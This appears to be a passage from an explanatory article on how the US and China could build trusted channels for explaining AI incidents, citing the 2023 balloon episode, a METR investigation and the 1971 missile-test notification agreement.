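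The receiving government also has to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A working line can go unanswered because a leader wants to show anger or needs time to agree on a story. The military memorandum promised in September could help if it required a reply within a set time, although a government in a crisis might ignore that requirement.

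Outside investigators can make an explanation more believable. METR's report on the July attack is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, although METR is also American and presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation. A Chinese official would give the report more weight if Chinese experts could question the investigators. But the report appeared more than six weeks after the attack, and governments in a crisis might have only hours.

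Using a warning channel routinely would help more than saving it for a disaster. The 1971 agreement required each side to announce certain missile tests, so officials had ordinary messages to send and could check those they received against their own sensor data. American and Chinese officials could exchange regular test messages and reports on accidents that are already public. Experts told VOA that sharing information about recent incidents would be a good start for the November talks. The Hugging Face attack would suit this purpose because OpenAI has already published its account, so Washington would have little to hide.
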